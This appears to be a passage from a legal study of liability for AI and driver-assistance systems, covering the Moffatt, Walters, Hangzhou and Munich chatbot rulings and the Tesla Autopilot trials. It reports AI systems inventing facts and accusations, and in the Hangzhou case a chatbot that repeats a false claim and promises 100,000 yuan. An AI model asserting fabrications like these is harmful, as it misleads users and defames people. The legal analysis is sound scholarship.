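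Under Priest and Klein's model, we would expect clear cases to settle, but not if a hearing is very cheap. If the car is worth A$50,000 and a hearing costs the two sides together only A$1,000 more than a settlement, a gap of just over 2 percentage points between their estimates of the buyer's chances is enough to prevent a deal. Cranwell also notes that the tribunal cannot order a losing buyer to pay the dealer's costs, which may tempt buyers to risk a hearing. If he is right about the clear outcomes, decisions from a cheap tribunal may represent ordinary disputes better than jury verdicts do, but he is giving one member's impression, not a count.

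### The cruise control that matched its manual

The 2020 *Parsons* decision is the closest of these cases to a claim about AI. Mr Parsons complained about the adaptive cruise control in a car from a Mitsubishi dealer, and the tribunal refused him a refund. The system adjusts the car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The manual he gave the tribunal warned that the system could briefly fail to detect a vehicle in front or could react to something else, and described when this might happen. He offered no expert evidence that his system had done anything outside those limits, and the driver could switch it off by pressing a button.

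The manual mattered in *Parsons* because it described how the system normally behaved. Without an expert, Mr Parsons could not show that his car was any worse than the description, and nobody seems to have asked whether the described behaviour was itself good enough. The statute also lets a seller defeat a claim over a known fault if it specifically pointed out the fault to the buyer before the sale, but a caution deep in a manual would not obviously meet that test. Cranwell draws the lesson that all vehicles have limits set by physics and the current state of technology. A developer could instead conclude that publishing a list of known errors may protect it, much as the leaflets protected European drug makers.

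If such a system injured someone in Europe, the new directive's rules on disclosure and presumed defects could make up for the lack of an expert. Mr Parsons, whose dispute was over the price of a car, had to produce the evidence himself.

Queensland already had a partial answer to this problem. Under a practice direction of September 2019, the tribunal generally appoints an independent assessor, usually an experienced mechanic, in claims over A$25,000. A one-day inspection costs A$1,200, which the parties normally split. QLS Proctor's *QCAT's use of assessors in 'lemon' vehicle cases* lists the questions the assessor must answer: whether the car has defects, what probably caused them, whether they were probably present at purchase, and what it would take to investigate and fix them. The assessor does not say whether the car is of acceptable quality, which the tribunal decides. Neither party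 may bring another expert on the same issues without permission.

The pandemic delayed the scheme, so it was probably not available to Mr Parsons. An assessor would make a large difference in a case like *Berry*, where a used car needed a new turbocharger and then a new engine soon after purchase. It is less certain that one would have helped Mr Parsons, because a mechanic who drives a car for a day may never see an intermittent detection error, and explaining one could require recordings and software that only the manufacturer has. Claims of up to A$25,000 get no assessor, because the fee would be too large a share of the amount in dispute.

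A buyer's win against a dealer may cost the manufacturer nothing, at least at first. The buyer can get a refund only from the supplier, here the dealer, which can then ask the manufacturer to reimburse it. The tribunal has discouraged dealers from bringing manufacturers into the buyer's case because it says this adds delay, and when Cranwell wrote in 2020, no dealer had started a separate reimbursement claim there. An AI deployer would be in the dealer's position, and if it absorbs the refunds, the developer has little reason to change its product in response.

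### A refund that reached the High Court

Tribunal decisions are easier to study when they are appealed, and one Australian buyer's refund went through every level of the courts. In January 2017 Zelko Begovic bought a new Mitsubishi Triton, a pickup truck, for A$39,500. The government-prescribed label on the windscreen gave its fuel consumption as 7.6 litres per 100 kilometres overall and 6.8 in faster driving outside towns. Based on his experience with an older Triton, Begovic expected about 8.5 litres rather than 6.8, but his fuel receipts suggested 12.44.

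Begovic took the case to the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal. The tribunal arranged a joint road test with the parties' agreement, and Mitsubishi's own equipment recorded an average of 8.5 litres. That was close to what Begovic had said he expected, but well above the 7.3 at which the parties had agreed to drop the case. He also called an automotive engineer, Andrea Winkelmann, who put the truck through the standard test cycle. Her results were 26.6 percent above the label overall and 36.8 percent above it for faster driving. She said that results from different laboratories normally differ by only one or two percent, and that the truck might have a serious technical fault, though she had not looked for one. Mitsubishi sent a service manager to argue its side, and the dealer did not attend.

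In 2019 the tribunal preferred Winkelmann's evidence and ordered the dealer to refund the full price. It found that the label was misleading and that the truck was not of acceptable quality and did not match its description. In effect, the tribunal compared the truck's performance with its label. The case differs from *Parsons* because Begovic had an expert and a figure on the windscreen against which to measure his truck.

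Mitsubishi appealed with senior counsel and new material about the official testing scheme, which the tribunal had not seen in any detail. In *Mitsubishi Motors Australia Ltd v Begovic* (2021), a Supreme Court of Victoria judge reversed the findings on quality and description but agreed that the label was misleading. The state's Court of Appeal upheld the finding on the label in 2022, reasoning that the law dictated the label's contents but did not force Mitsubishi to sell the truck.

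The High Court of Australia dismissed Begovic's claim in *Mitsubishi Motors Australia Ltd v Begovic* (2023), almost seven years after the purchase. All five judges held that the general ban on misleading conduct does not cover conduct that another consumer protection law requires. They relied on a 1977 decision about a notice that credit companies had to give their customers. Because Mitsubishi had to put those figures on the windscreen, displaying them could not breach the ban, and the judges did not need to decide what the label conveyed to buyers. Although Mitsubishi and the dealer won, the court ordered them to pay Begovic's costs in the High Court.

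None of the courts found that the truck used less fuel than Winkelmann had measured. The appeals changed the legal question, so the tribunal's answer no longer mattered. The law firm Ashurst points out in *High Court says Australian Consumer Law gives way to specialised consumer protection* that Mitsubishi might still have lost if it had voluntarily told Begovic that his truck matched the one tested. Similarly, if a law required an AI developer to publish a score from an official test, Australian buyers probably could not sue on the ground that the score itself was misleading, but they could still sue over a claim that the developer had chosen to put in its advertising.

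One case is weak evidence of how often appeals favour companies, but it does show why the cases that reach appeal are unusual. Begovic wanted his A$39,500 back, while Mitsubishi had the same kind of label on every new vehicle it sold in Australia. The side with more at stake in the rule has more reason to keep appealing, so appeal decisions will tend to address the questions that matter to manufacturers.

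### Medical and banking claims in India

India's consumer commissions hear claims about both money and injuries, whereas New Zealand's tribunal cannot hear injury claims and the Queensland cases are about the price of a car. A 1986 Act created the commissions at district, state and national level, and a 2019 Act replaced that Act. Members who need not be lawyers sit with a legally qualified president. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that patients who pay for treatment can bring claims to the commissions.

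The formal standard for doctors is negligence. A doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion is normally not negligent. Proving a departure from such practice would seem to require another doctor's opinion, and in 2009 India's Supreme Court told consumer commissions to get one before calling on the accused doctor to answer. In 2010, in *V. Kishan Rao v. Nikhil Super Speciality Hospital*, the court refused to apply that rule to every case.

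Kishan Rao's wife went into hospital with fever and chills. The hospital treated her for typhoid, and she died soon after she was transferred to another hospital, where she tested positive for malaria and negative for typhoid. The district forum awarded Rao 200,000 rupees. The state commission overturned the award because he had not produced an expert, and the national commission agreed. The Supreme Court restored the award. It held that expert evidence is necessary only in complicated cases, and here a doctor from the first hospital had admitted that he had not treated the patient for malaria.

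The test result and the admission took the place of expert evidence. Mr Parsons might have won in the same way if his car had kept a recording that showed a lorry directly ahead while the system reported a clear road. The ruling helps claimants more when the records make an error obvious than when they need an expert to say whether an unusual decision was reasonable.

Claims about money can also fail because the dispute is unsuited to a consumer commission. In *City Union Bank v. R. Chandramohan* (2023), a company's managing director complained that a bank had paid two of the company's drafts into the wrong account. The state and national commissions ruled for him, but the Supreme Court reversed their decisions. It held that commissions, whose procedure is brief, should not decide disputes that depend on heavily contested facts or allegations of fraud. On that reasoning, a bank whose AI agent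 had sent money to a swindler could argue that the customer should sue in an ordinary court.

These appeals show what evidence the Supreme Court accepts, but not how often patients or bank customers win. A patient who loses in a district commission because they had no expert will seldom reach the Supreme Court. The 2019 Act also lets people injured by defective products bring claims before the commissions, which can send goods to a laboratory when a defect needs testing. Laboratory testing works for contaminated food or a faulty pressure cooker, but it would be much harder to apply to an AI model that runs on the developer's servers and may have changed since the accident.

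### From a refund to an injury

Refund cases probably make injury claims look easier to win than they are. A buyer who wants a refund has to show that the product failed. An injured person must also show that the failure caused the injury, and the defendant may argue that the person was careless. If Mr Parsons's cruise control had missed a lorry and he had crashed, proof of a fault would have won him a refund, but in an injury claim the manufacturer could still have argued that he should have braked.

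The cost of proof has the opposite effect. An assessor's fee of A$1,200 is a serious deterrent in a dispute over an A$15,000 car but trivial in a claim for a lifetime of care. People with severe injuries can more easily find a lawyer who will pay for experts, so fewer of their claims should fail as *Parsons* did. The tribunal cases are probably a better guide to small harms from AI, such as a damaged fence or a cancelled booking, where nobody will pay for an engineer.

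Companies also defend the two kinds of claim differently. For a dealer, taking back one troublesome car and reselling it may be cheaper than arguing. A manufacturer accused of an unsafe design has more reason to fight, even over a small award. Mitsubishi fought a refund all the way to the High Court once the decision put its labels in question. An AI developer would have a similar reason to appeal if a tribunal's reasoning applied to every copy of its model.

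## Three rulings on chatbots that gave false answers

Mr Parsons lost in Queensland because he could not show that his cruise control performed worse than its manual described. A chatbot's false answer is easier to prove, since the user can save a screenshot and compare it with the facts. It is harder to show that the company behind the chatbot failed to take reasonable care. Adjudicators in Canada, the US state of Georgia and China have each ruled on that question under a fault-based standard. The Canadian claimant won with almost no evidence about the chatbot, and the other two claimants lost.

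### A bereavement fare in British Columbia

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no requests after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare in both directions and applied six days later. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

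Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims body, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Neither side had a lawyer, and there was no oral hearing. Moffatt had not named a legal ground, so the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed on that ground, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

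In one short paragraph on negligence, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but it had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one against the other. Neither side offered evidence about how the chatbot worked, who had tested it, how often it was wrong or what better checks would have cost. Moffatt had to prove carelessness on the balance of probabilities, but two contradictory statements on one website were enough because the airline gave no explanation for them. Rivers also wrote, without mentioning care, that Air Canada is "responsible for all the information on its website". The standard he applied was therefore close to strict liability for what a company publishes about its own services.

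The airline's other arguments failed for similar reasons. It claimed that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also relied on a contract term without producing the contract. It offered no figure for the bereavement fare, so Rivers assumed that any evidence it had would not have helped it, and accepted the $380 each way that Moffatt had been quoted by telephone. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The award is $10 too low because the decision adds up the two ticket prices incorrectly.

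Hedley (2024), writing to other academics days later in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". That is fair, but many small claims about AI will probably get no closer attention. With $880 in dispute, hiring an engineer would not have been worth the money for either side. If the airline had shown that its staff put 2,000 test questions to the chatbot every month and found 1 percent of the answers wrong, Rivers would have had to decide whether that was good enough, and the case would be a much better guide to what reasonable care requires.

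### Warnings and an expert in Georgia

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised the excerpts he pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it summarised a suit that did not exist, in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had seen ChatGPT invent things before. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

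The claim survived two motions by OpenAI to dismiss it, one in federal court and one in state court, according to the brief that Walters filed in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County (2025). On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) gives three independent reasons for the ruling: no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had not shown any recoverable loss.

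Warnings helped OpenAI on both of the first two points. Its terms told users that they must evaluate the output for accuracy, and Riehl had seen repeated notices about mistakes. Cason relied on these warnings in deciding what a reader like him could have believed, and again in deciding whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) quotes her finding that it had, through its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce errors and its "robust and recurrent warnings" to users.

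The formal standard was ordinary negligence, which compares OpenAI's conduct with that of a reasonable publisher in its position. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistaken output no matter how much care it had taken. OpenAI's expert testified about the company's work on reducing errors, and Walters called no witness to contradict him.

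Cason was right that knowing a product will sometimes fail is not in itself negligent. Under the Hand formula, a claimant has to identify a precaution that was worth its cost. An expert for Walters might have asked what it would have cost to stop ChatGPT from summarising a document that nobody had pasted in. Without that evidence, the judge had only OpenAI's account of its precautions. The ruling is weak evidence of how a court would rule if both sides had called experts.

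Walters also had to meet the higher standard of "actual malice" because Cason considered him a public figure. He had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Cason found no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this particular output would probably be false. But in the suits against Ford and General Motors, general knowledge that some customers would burn was enough to support punitive damages. An AI developer's internal records of its error rate should therefore be less dangerous in a defamation suit than in a suit over an injury.

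Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the suit was too weak to teach much, but he sees a problem with using industry practice as the measure. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets its industry's standard and so will nearly always meet it, while smaller firms may not. Hand avoided this problem in the tug case by not treating the industry's custom as conclusive. AEI is more hopeful and thinks the ruling gives other developers a reason to make similar efforts. That is true for firms that lag behind their rivals, but the ruling gives the leader little reason to do more.

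### The false campus in Hangzhou

In June 2025 a Mr Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that the university did not have. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and said he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. It admitted the error only after he pasted in details from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan (about US$1,400).

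The court dismissed the claim and announced the result on 29 December 2025, but had not published the judgment by February 2026. Neither side appealed. The main accounts are CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, and Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a newspaper page that includes comments from a judge of the court and a law professor.

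Chinese law makes producers strictly liable for defective products, while the general rule for other harms requires fault. The judges applied the general rule to the chatbot because the national regulation on generative AI calls it a service. They also reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable standard for inspecting its quality, that its information is not normally highly dangerous in the sense of the Civil Code, and that the provider cannot adequately foresee or control what it generates. They added that strict liability might hold back the industry.

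The reasoning about control differs from American product law, where strict liability does not usually excuse a maker who could not control a flaw, as with the exploding bottle. The reasoning about quality standards is stronger, because a court would need some way to decide which answers, among millions on every subject, make the whole system defective. The European Union's new directive does treat software as a product, but it would not have helped Mr Liang, who had suffered no injury or damage.

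Under the fault rule, the court described three duties:

- The provider must screen strictly for content that the law prohibits.
- It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings where a user's safety or property is at stake.
- It must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry to make answers more accurate.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in the newspaper that the first duty requires the provider to achieve a result. If its system generates prohibited content, the provider is at fault, however carefully it screened. For that kind of content, the fault rule works like strict liability. For accuracy, the provider only has to make a reasonable effort.

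The company displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It also showed that it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before answering, and that it had completed the required security filing. The court held that this was reasonable care. As CTILS describes the ruling, a provider must match the average level of the market, and exceed it if its service offers medical advice, counselling or emotional companionship. Mr Liang offered no evidence that he had missed an application or spent money, and the court found that the false answer had not affected his decisions, so his claim would probably have failed under strict liability too.

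The court did not treat the promise of 100,000 yuan as the company's promise. The judges reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as the company's agent or messenger, and that the company had not used the chatbot to make an offer. Rivers had also refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but he concluded that its words were the airline's own. The difference makes sense on the facts, because a customer can reasonably believe a 90-day deadline on an airline's website, but not an offer of a large sum made in the middle of an argument with a chatbot.

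Xiao Wan, the judge who commented on the case, wrote that heavy liability at an early stage could discourage innovation, and that a fault rule lets courts develop the standard of care as the technology changes. But if the standard is average practice, it will rise only when most of the industry improves.

### Would other Chinese courts be as strict?

Mr Liang's complete defeat is unusual compared with the results of ordinary Chinese injury cases. *Ordinary Tort Litigation in China* (Liebman, 2020) covers 336 cases that one county court in Hubei province decided between 2009 and 2013. Claimants received something in all but three. In the 315 cases where the decision recorded the amount claimed, 81 percent of claimants received at least half of it.

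Judges often departed from the written rules to reach these results. Pei Guosong, drunk and unlicensed, died when he rode a motorcycle into the back of a parked tractor. The police held him mainly responsible and the tractor's owner partly responsible. The court also made a farmer pay because he had been drying rice on the road. It ordered the local road safety office to pay 10 percent of the loss, though Liebman finds no basis for this in Chinese law. In another case, a disabled man disappeared while at work. The judges found no negligence but ordered the employer to pay his parents 20,000 yuan.

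The court did not always favour claimants. Drivers without compulsory insurance were supposed to pay what that insurance would have covered, regardless of fault. The court applied this rule in only 16 of the 65 cases with such defendants, and clearly should have applied it in at least 11 others. Judges told Liebman they did not want to issue unenforceable judgments against poor defendants. They preferred to "make the insurance company pay", and insurers almost never succeeded in arguing that a policy did not cover an accident.

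There are good reasons to doubt that a person misled by a chatbot would be treated as generously. Traffic accidents made up 280 of the 336 cases, and compulsory insurance pays accident victims up to a limit even when the insured driver was not at fault, so much of the high success rate comes from the written law. Police reports, which have no equivalent for a chatbot's answer, also settled most questions of blame before the parties reached court. Judges followed the police report in 192 of the 208 cases where they divided fault after one.

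The judges' motives in the traffic cases may not apply to chatbot cases either. Liebman argues that they wanted to prevent protests and petitions by injured people and bereaved families, many of them poor, in a place with little social insurance. Mr Liang could not prove any loss. The traffic insurers were mostly state-owned and did not protest about paying too much, whereas an AI company has a strong reason to appeal a ruling that would apply to millions of users. The Hangzhou judges also expected other courts to read their ruling, in what the press called the first case of its kind in China, while judges in a county traffic case write mainly for the parties.

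Liebman's sample covers one county, leaves out nearly all the disputes that ended in mediation, and is more than a decade old. Some Chinese scholars suggested to him that court reforms since 2014 had brought decisions closer to the written law. Liebman doubted this because, in his first look at later traffic cases from across the country, claimants still recovered something more than 99 percent of the time.

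His findings would matter more if a chatbot's advice contributed to a death. The family would have the kind of claim that worried judges in Hubei, and the developer would be the party best able to pay. The Hangzhou court's stricter duties for health and companionship services would give a judge a legal reason to find fault. But the concern for the AI industry that influenced the Hangzhou ruling would still favour the developer, and no compulsory insurance would cover the cost. The Hubei pattern is more likely to appear in traffic accidents involving driver-assistance systems, because the same insurance and police reports would apply.

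### A German court rejects the warnings defence

Google lost a case in May 2026 despite making an argument that had worked for OpenAI. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishing companies to fraud. According to the judgment of the Munich Regional Court I (2026), the summaries claimed, among other things, that one of the companies lured customers into "subscription traps" and kept demanding payment from people who had already paid. The court ordered Google to stop repeating the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

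The judges held that the German precedent protecting search engines from direct liability for listing other people's pages did not cover AI Overviews. *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (PPC Land, 2026) gives their reasons: the summaries were in Google's own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges rejected this argument because the summary could be understood on its own and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal. By October, two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce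 A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026).

Unlike Walters, the publishers in the Munich case asked for an injunction, for which German law requires neither fault nor proof of financial loss. Google's investment in accuracy was therefore no defence. If the publishers sued for damages, they would normally have to show fault, and evidence like OpenAI's could matter again.

### Why one company paid and two did not

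| Case | Defendant | Evidence of care | Loss shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Airline using a chatbot on its own site | None | C$650.88 | Claimant won |
| *Walters* | Developer of a general chatbot | Warnings, work on errors, an unopposed expert | None | Developer won |
| Hangzhou | Developer of a general chatbot | Warnings, retrieval, security filing | None | Developer won |
| Munich | Developer of AI search summaries | Irrelevant to an injunction | Not required | Order to stop |

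The simplest explanation for the first three results is that only Moffatt showed a loss. Moffatt had paid too much for two flights, while Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage and Mr Liang could not prove any. The developers in the Walters and Liang cases would probably have won even if they had taken poor care. Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, concludes from four cases in China, the United States and Germany that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing the risk of false answers. That fits what the judges wrote about duties, but the failed claims in Georgia and Hangzhou do not show how demanding those duties would be if a claimant had suffered a serious loss.

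The defendant's role probably matters as well. Air Canada, a deployer, knew its own refund rule and could easily have checked the chatbot's answers about it. In the Hand formula, B (the burden of taking precautions) was therefore small, though Rivers never made the calculation. The developer of a general chatbot cannot check every answer in advance, as the Hangzhou court recognised. If Moffatt had got the same wrong rule from ChatGPT and lost the same money, the claim would probably have failed, because OpenAI could have pointed to its warnings and would have had no page on its own website contradicting the chatbot.

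It is harder to tell how much the outcomes depended on the forum and how much on the evidence. Neither Rivers nor Cason had evidence from the claimant about what a careful company would have done. Rivers expected the airline to explain its chatbot's error, while Cason expected Walters to prove that OpenAI should have prevented the error in his case. A tribunal set up for people without lawyers has good reason to ask the company for an explanation, because the company has the information. The Queensland tribunal did not ask for one in Mr Parsons's case, but Moffatt had a page from the airline's website that contradicted the chatbot.

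The companies also put very different amounts of effort into defending these cases. Air Canada sent an employee to argue over $880 and did not submit the contract it relied on. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms, by Goldman's count, against a plaintiff who admitted suffering no damage. Like Mitsubishi, OpenAI had more at stake in the ruling than in the claim. Developers have more reason to settle when the loss is large and well documented, so the published rulings may make their legal position look safer than it is.

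## The Tesla Autopilot trials

The chatbot developers won in Georgia and Hangzhou partly because the claimants could not show a loss. The people who sued Tesla over Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in its electric cars, had lost relatives or suffered serious injuries, so their cases depended on defect and fault. Tesla won two jury trials in California in 2023, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered it to pay about $243 million. All three crashes happened in 2019 and involved similar technology, but the trials differed in so many other ways that it is hard to tell why the verdicts were different.

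### What Autopilot did and what Tesla told drivers

In 2019, Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept the car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept it in its lane. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation, which means the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The car monitored attention by sensing the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Drivers who ignored its alerts got a "strikeout", which locked them out of Autopilot, but they could get it back by shifting into Park and then into Drive.

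Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and to pay full attention. Each time drivers switched Autosteer on, a message on the screen reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla's advertising gave a different impression. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the Miami case, describes both the warnings and the advertising. One Tesla commercial claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In a 2017 talk, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove.

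### Two verdicts for Tesla in California

Justine Hsu said that her Model S swerved into a kerb in Los Angeles while on Autopilot, and that the airbag broke her jaw. Tesla replied that she had used Autopilot on city streets despite the warning in the manual. In April 2023 the jury awarded her nothing. Jurors told reporters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself, and that they blamed the driver's inattention.

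The second trial was the first over a death. Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 miles per hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were severely injured. The claimants in *Molander v. Tesla* argued that Autopilot had steered the car off the road. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023 the jury found no manufacturing defect by nine votes to three, the narrowest margin California allows for a civil verdict.

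Fortune (2023) listed the fatal Autopilot suits then pending, including one by the family of Walter Huang, an engineer whose Model X hit a concrete barrier near San Francisco in 2018. He had been playing a game on his phone. Tesla settled with the family for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just before trial. A draft verdict form on Trellis, a database of court filings, appears to come from this case. Under it, jurors would have had to decide whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would have expected, even if the driver had misused it.

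### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. On roads of that type, the cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour. McGee was going 62 because he was pressing the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking but left the automatic steering on. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not brake or sound an alert about them. It ran past the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

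McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that it was his job to stop at the sign. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 strikeouts, often less than ten minutes apart. He had already received one on that trip and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded the strikeouts but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

The claimants, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo, originally made four claims. According to midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), the judge dismissed those for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, leaving defective design and failure to warn for the jury. The claimants criticised three features of the design:

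- Autopilot worked on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.
- The car checked for hands on the wheel, not for eyes on the road.
- The emergency braking did not respond to hazards outside the car's lane.

### What the Miami jury had to decide

Florida uses both the consumer-expectations test and the 1998 Restatement's version of the risk-utility test. Under a state statute, jurors must also judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. A warning must be accurate, clear and unambiguous, but a manufacturer need not warn of dangers that are obvious or already known to the user.

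Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that it should have won under all of these rules. It said that no car sold in 2019 could have stopped in those conditions, and that requiring cars to brake for objects outside their lane would have caused accidents by making them brake unnecessarily. Of more than 70 models with driver assistance, only one, a Cadillac, used maps to limit where the system worked, and only four used a camera to watch the driver. McGee had not read the manual, so a better one would not have helped, and for the last 20 seconds he had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator. The claimants' experts admitted that a driver without Autopilot might also have looked down for his phone.

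Tesla's defence was weakest on the type of road. The Cadillac showed that limiting a system by location was feasible in 2019, and Tesla's own software already applied a lower speed limit away from highways. Tesla answered that its system followed lane markings, not maps, and that a location limit would have taken a useful safety feature away from careful drivers. Its figures on other models were evidence of custom, which courts have not treated as conclusive since the case of the tugs without radios.

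After about seven hours of deliberation, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It put the claimants' losses at about $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo, whose lawyers had requested $54 million. McGee had settled with the claimants separately, and Tesla owed only its own share of the losses, about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The $329 million in the title of aggregoctt's *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict* is the sum of the punitive damages and the full losses, including McGee's share.

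The verdict does not show which of the three design theories persuaded the jurors, whether the warnings did, or how the jury arrived at 33 percent. The jurors may have thought Autopilot encouraged McGee's inattention, or settled on a third as a compromise.

### Crash data and Musk's promises

After the crash, Tesla repeatedly denied having some of the car's data. The claimants hired a forensic expert who found it, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, a reprint of an Associated Press report. Tesla called its denials an honest mistake and pointed out in its motion that Judge Bloom had found no bad faith and no harm to the claimants' case.

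The judge decided that the data dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages because it concerned what Tesla did after the crash, but she let the claimants argue that it showed Tesla knew its design was defective. Mary Cummings, one of the claimants' experts, later told a reporter that the jury had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. Cummings was not in the jury room, so this is weak evidence of what the jurors thought. If she was right, they used the evidence for a purpose the judge had ruled out.

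Musk's statements had a similarly limited role. There was no evidence that McGee had heard them, and he did not believe they had influenced his purchase. The judge still admitted general statements about Autopilot because they could help show what an ordinary consumer would expect, and the consumer-expectations test does not depend on what one driver believed. At the close of the evidence, she ruled that the jury could not punish Tesla for them. Tesla says the claimants' lawyers nevertheless asked jurors to send a message that would make the company choose its words more carefully. WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants, thinks the size of the award shows how strongly marketing can affect jurors. That is plausible, but the jury also heard about Tesla's knowledge of earlier crashes, and nobody can separate the two effects.

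Product manuals helped both defendants and claimants. In Queensland, Mr Parsons lost his claim over cruise control because the manual described its limits. In Miami, Tesla's manual also showed that the company knew Autosteer was unsuitable for roads with crossing traffic, yet drivers could switch it on there. The same argument could succeed against the maker of a robot mower if the manual warned against mowing at dusk but the mower still started then.

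### Post-trial rulings and the appeal

Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending in August.

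The punitive award is the part most likely to change. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, and the two sides disagree about which compensation counts. If the full $129 million counts, the limit is $387 million and the award would stand. If only Tesla's share counts, the limit is about $128 million and the total falls to roughly $170 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least apply the lower Florida limit, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the electric-car site Electrek.

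Tesla's best argument for paying no punitive damages comes from another Florida case, *Tesla v. Banner* (2025). Jeremy Banner died in 2019 when his Model 3 hit a lorry that was crossing a highway. A Florida appeal court refused to let his estate seek punitive damages. The court held that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", that it met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Judge Bloom thought her case was different because there was evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and that other manufacturers could avoid it. Tesla replies that Banner's estate offered nearly identical evidence.

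The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed jointly with three other industry groups, warns that such verdicts will make manufacturers abandon new safety features. That may happen in some cases, but a manufacturer could address the claimants' first criticism by restricting an existing feature to the roads it was designed for.

### Why Miami was different

| | *Hsu* (2023) | *Molander* (2023) | *Benavides* (2025) |
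|---|---|---|---|
| Court | State, California | State, California | Federal, Florida |
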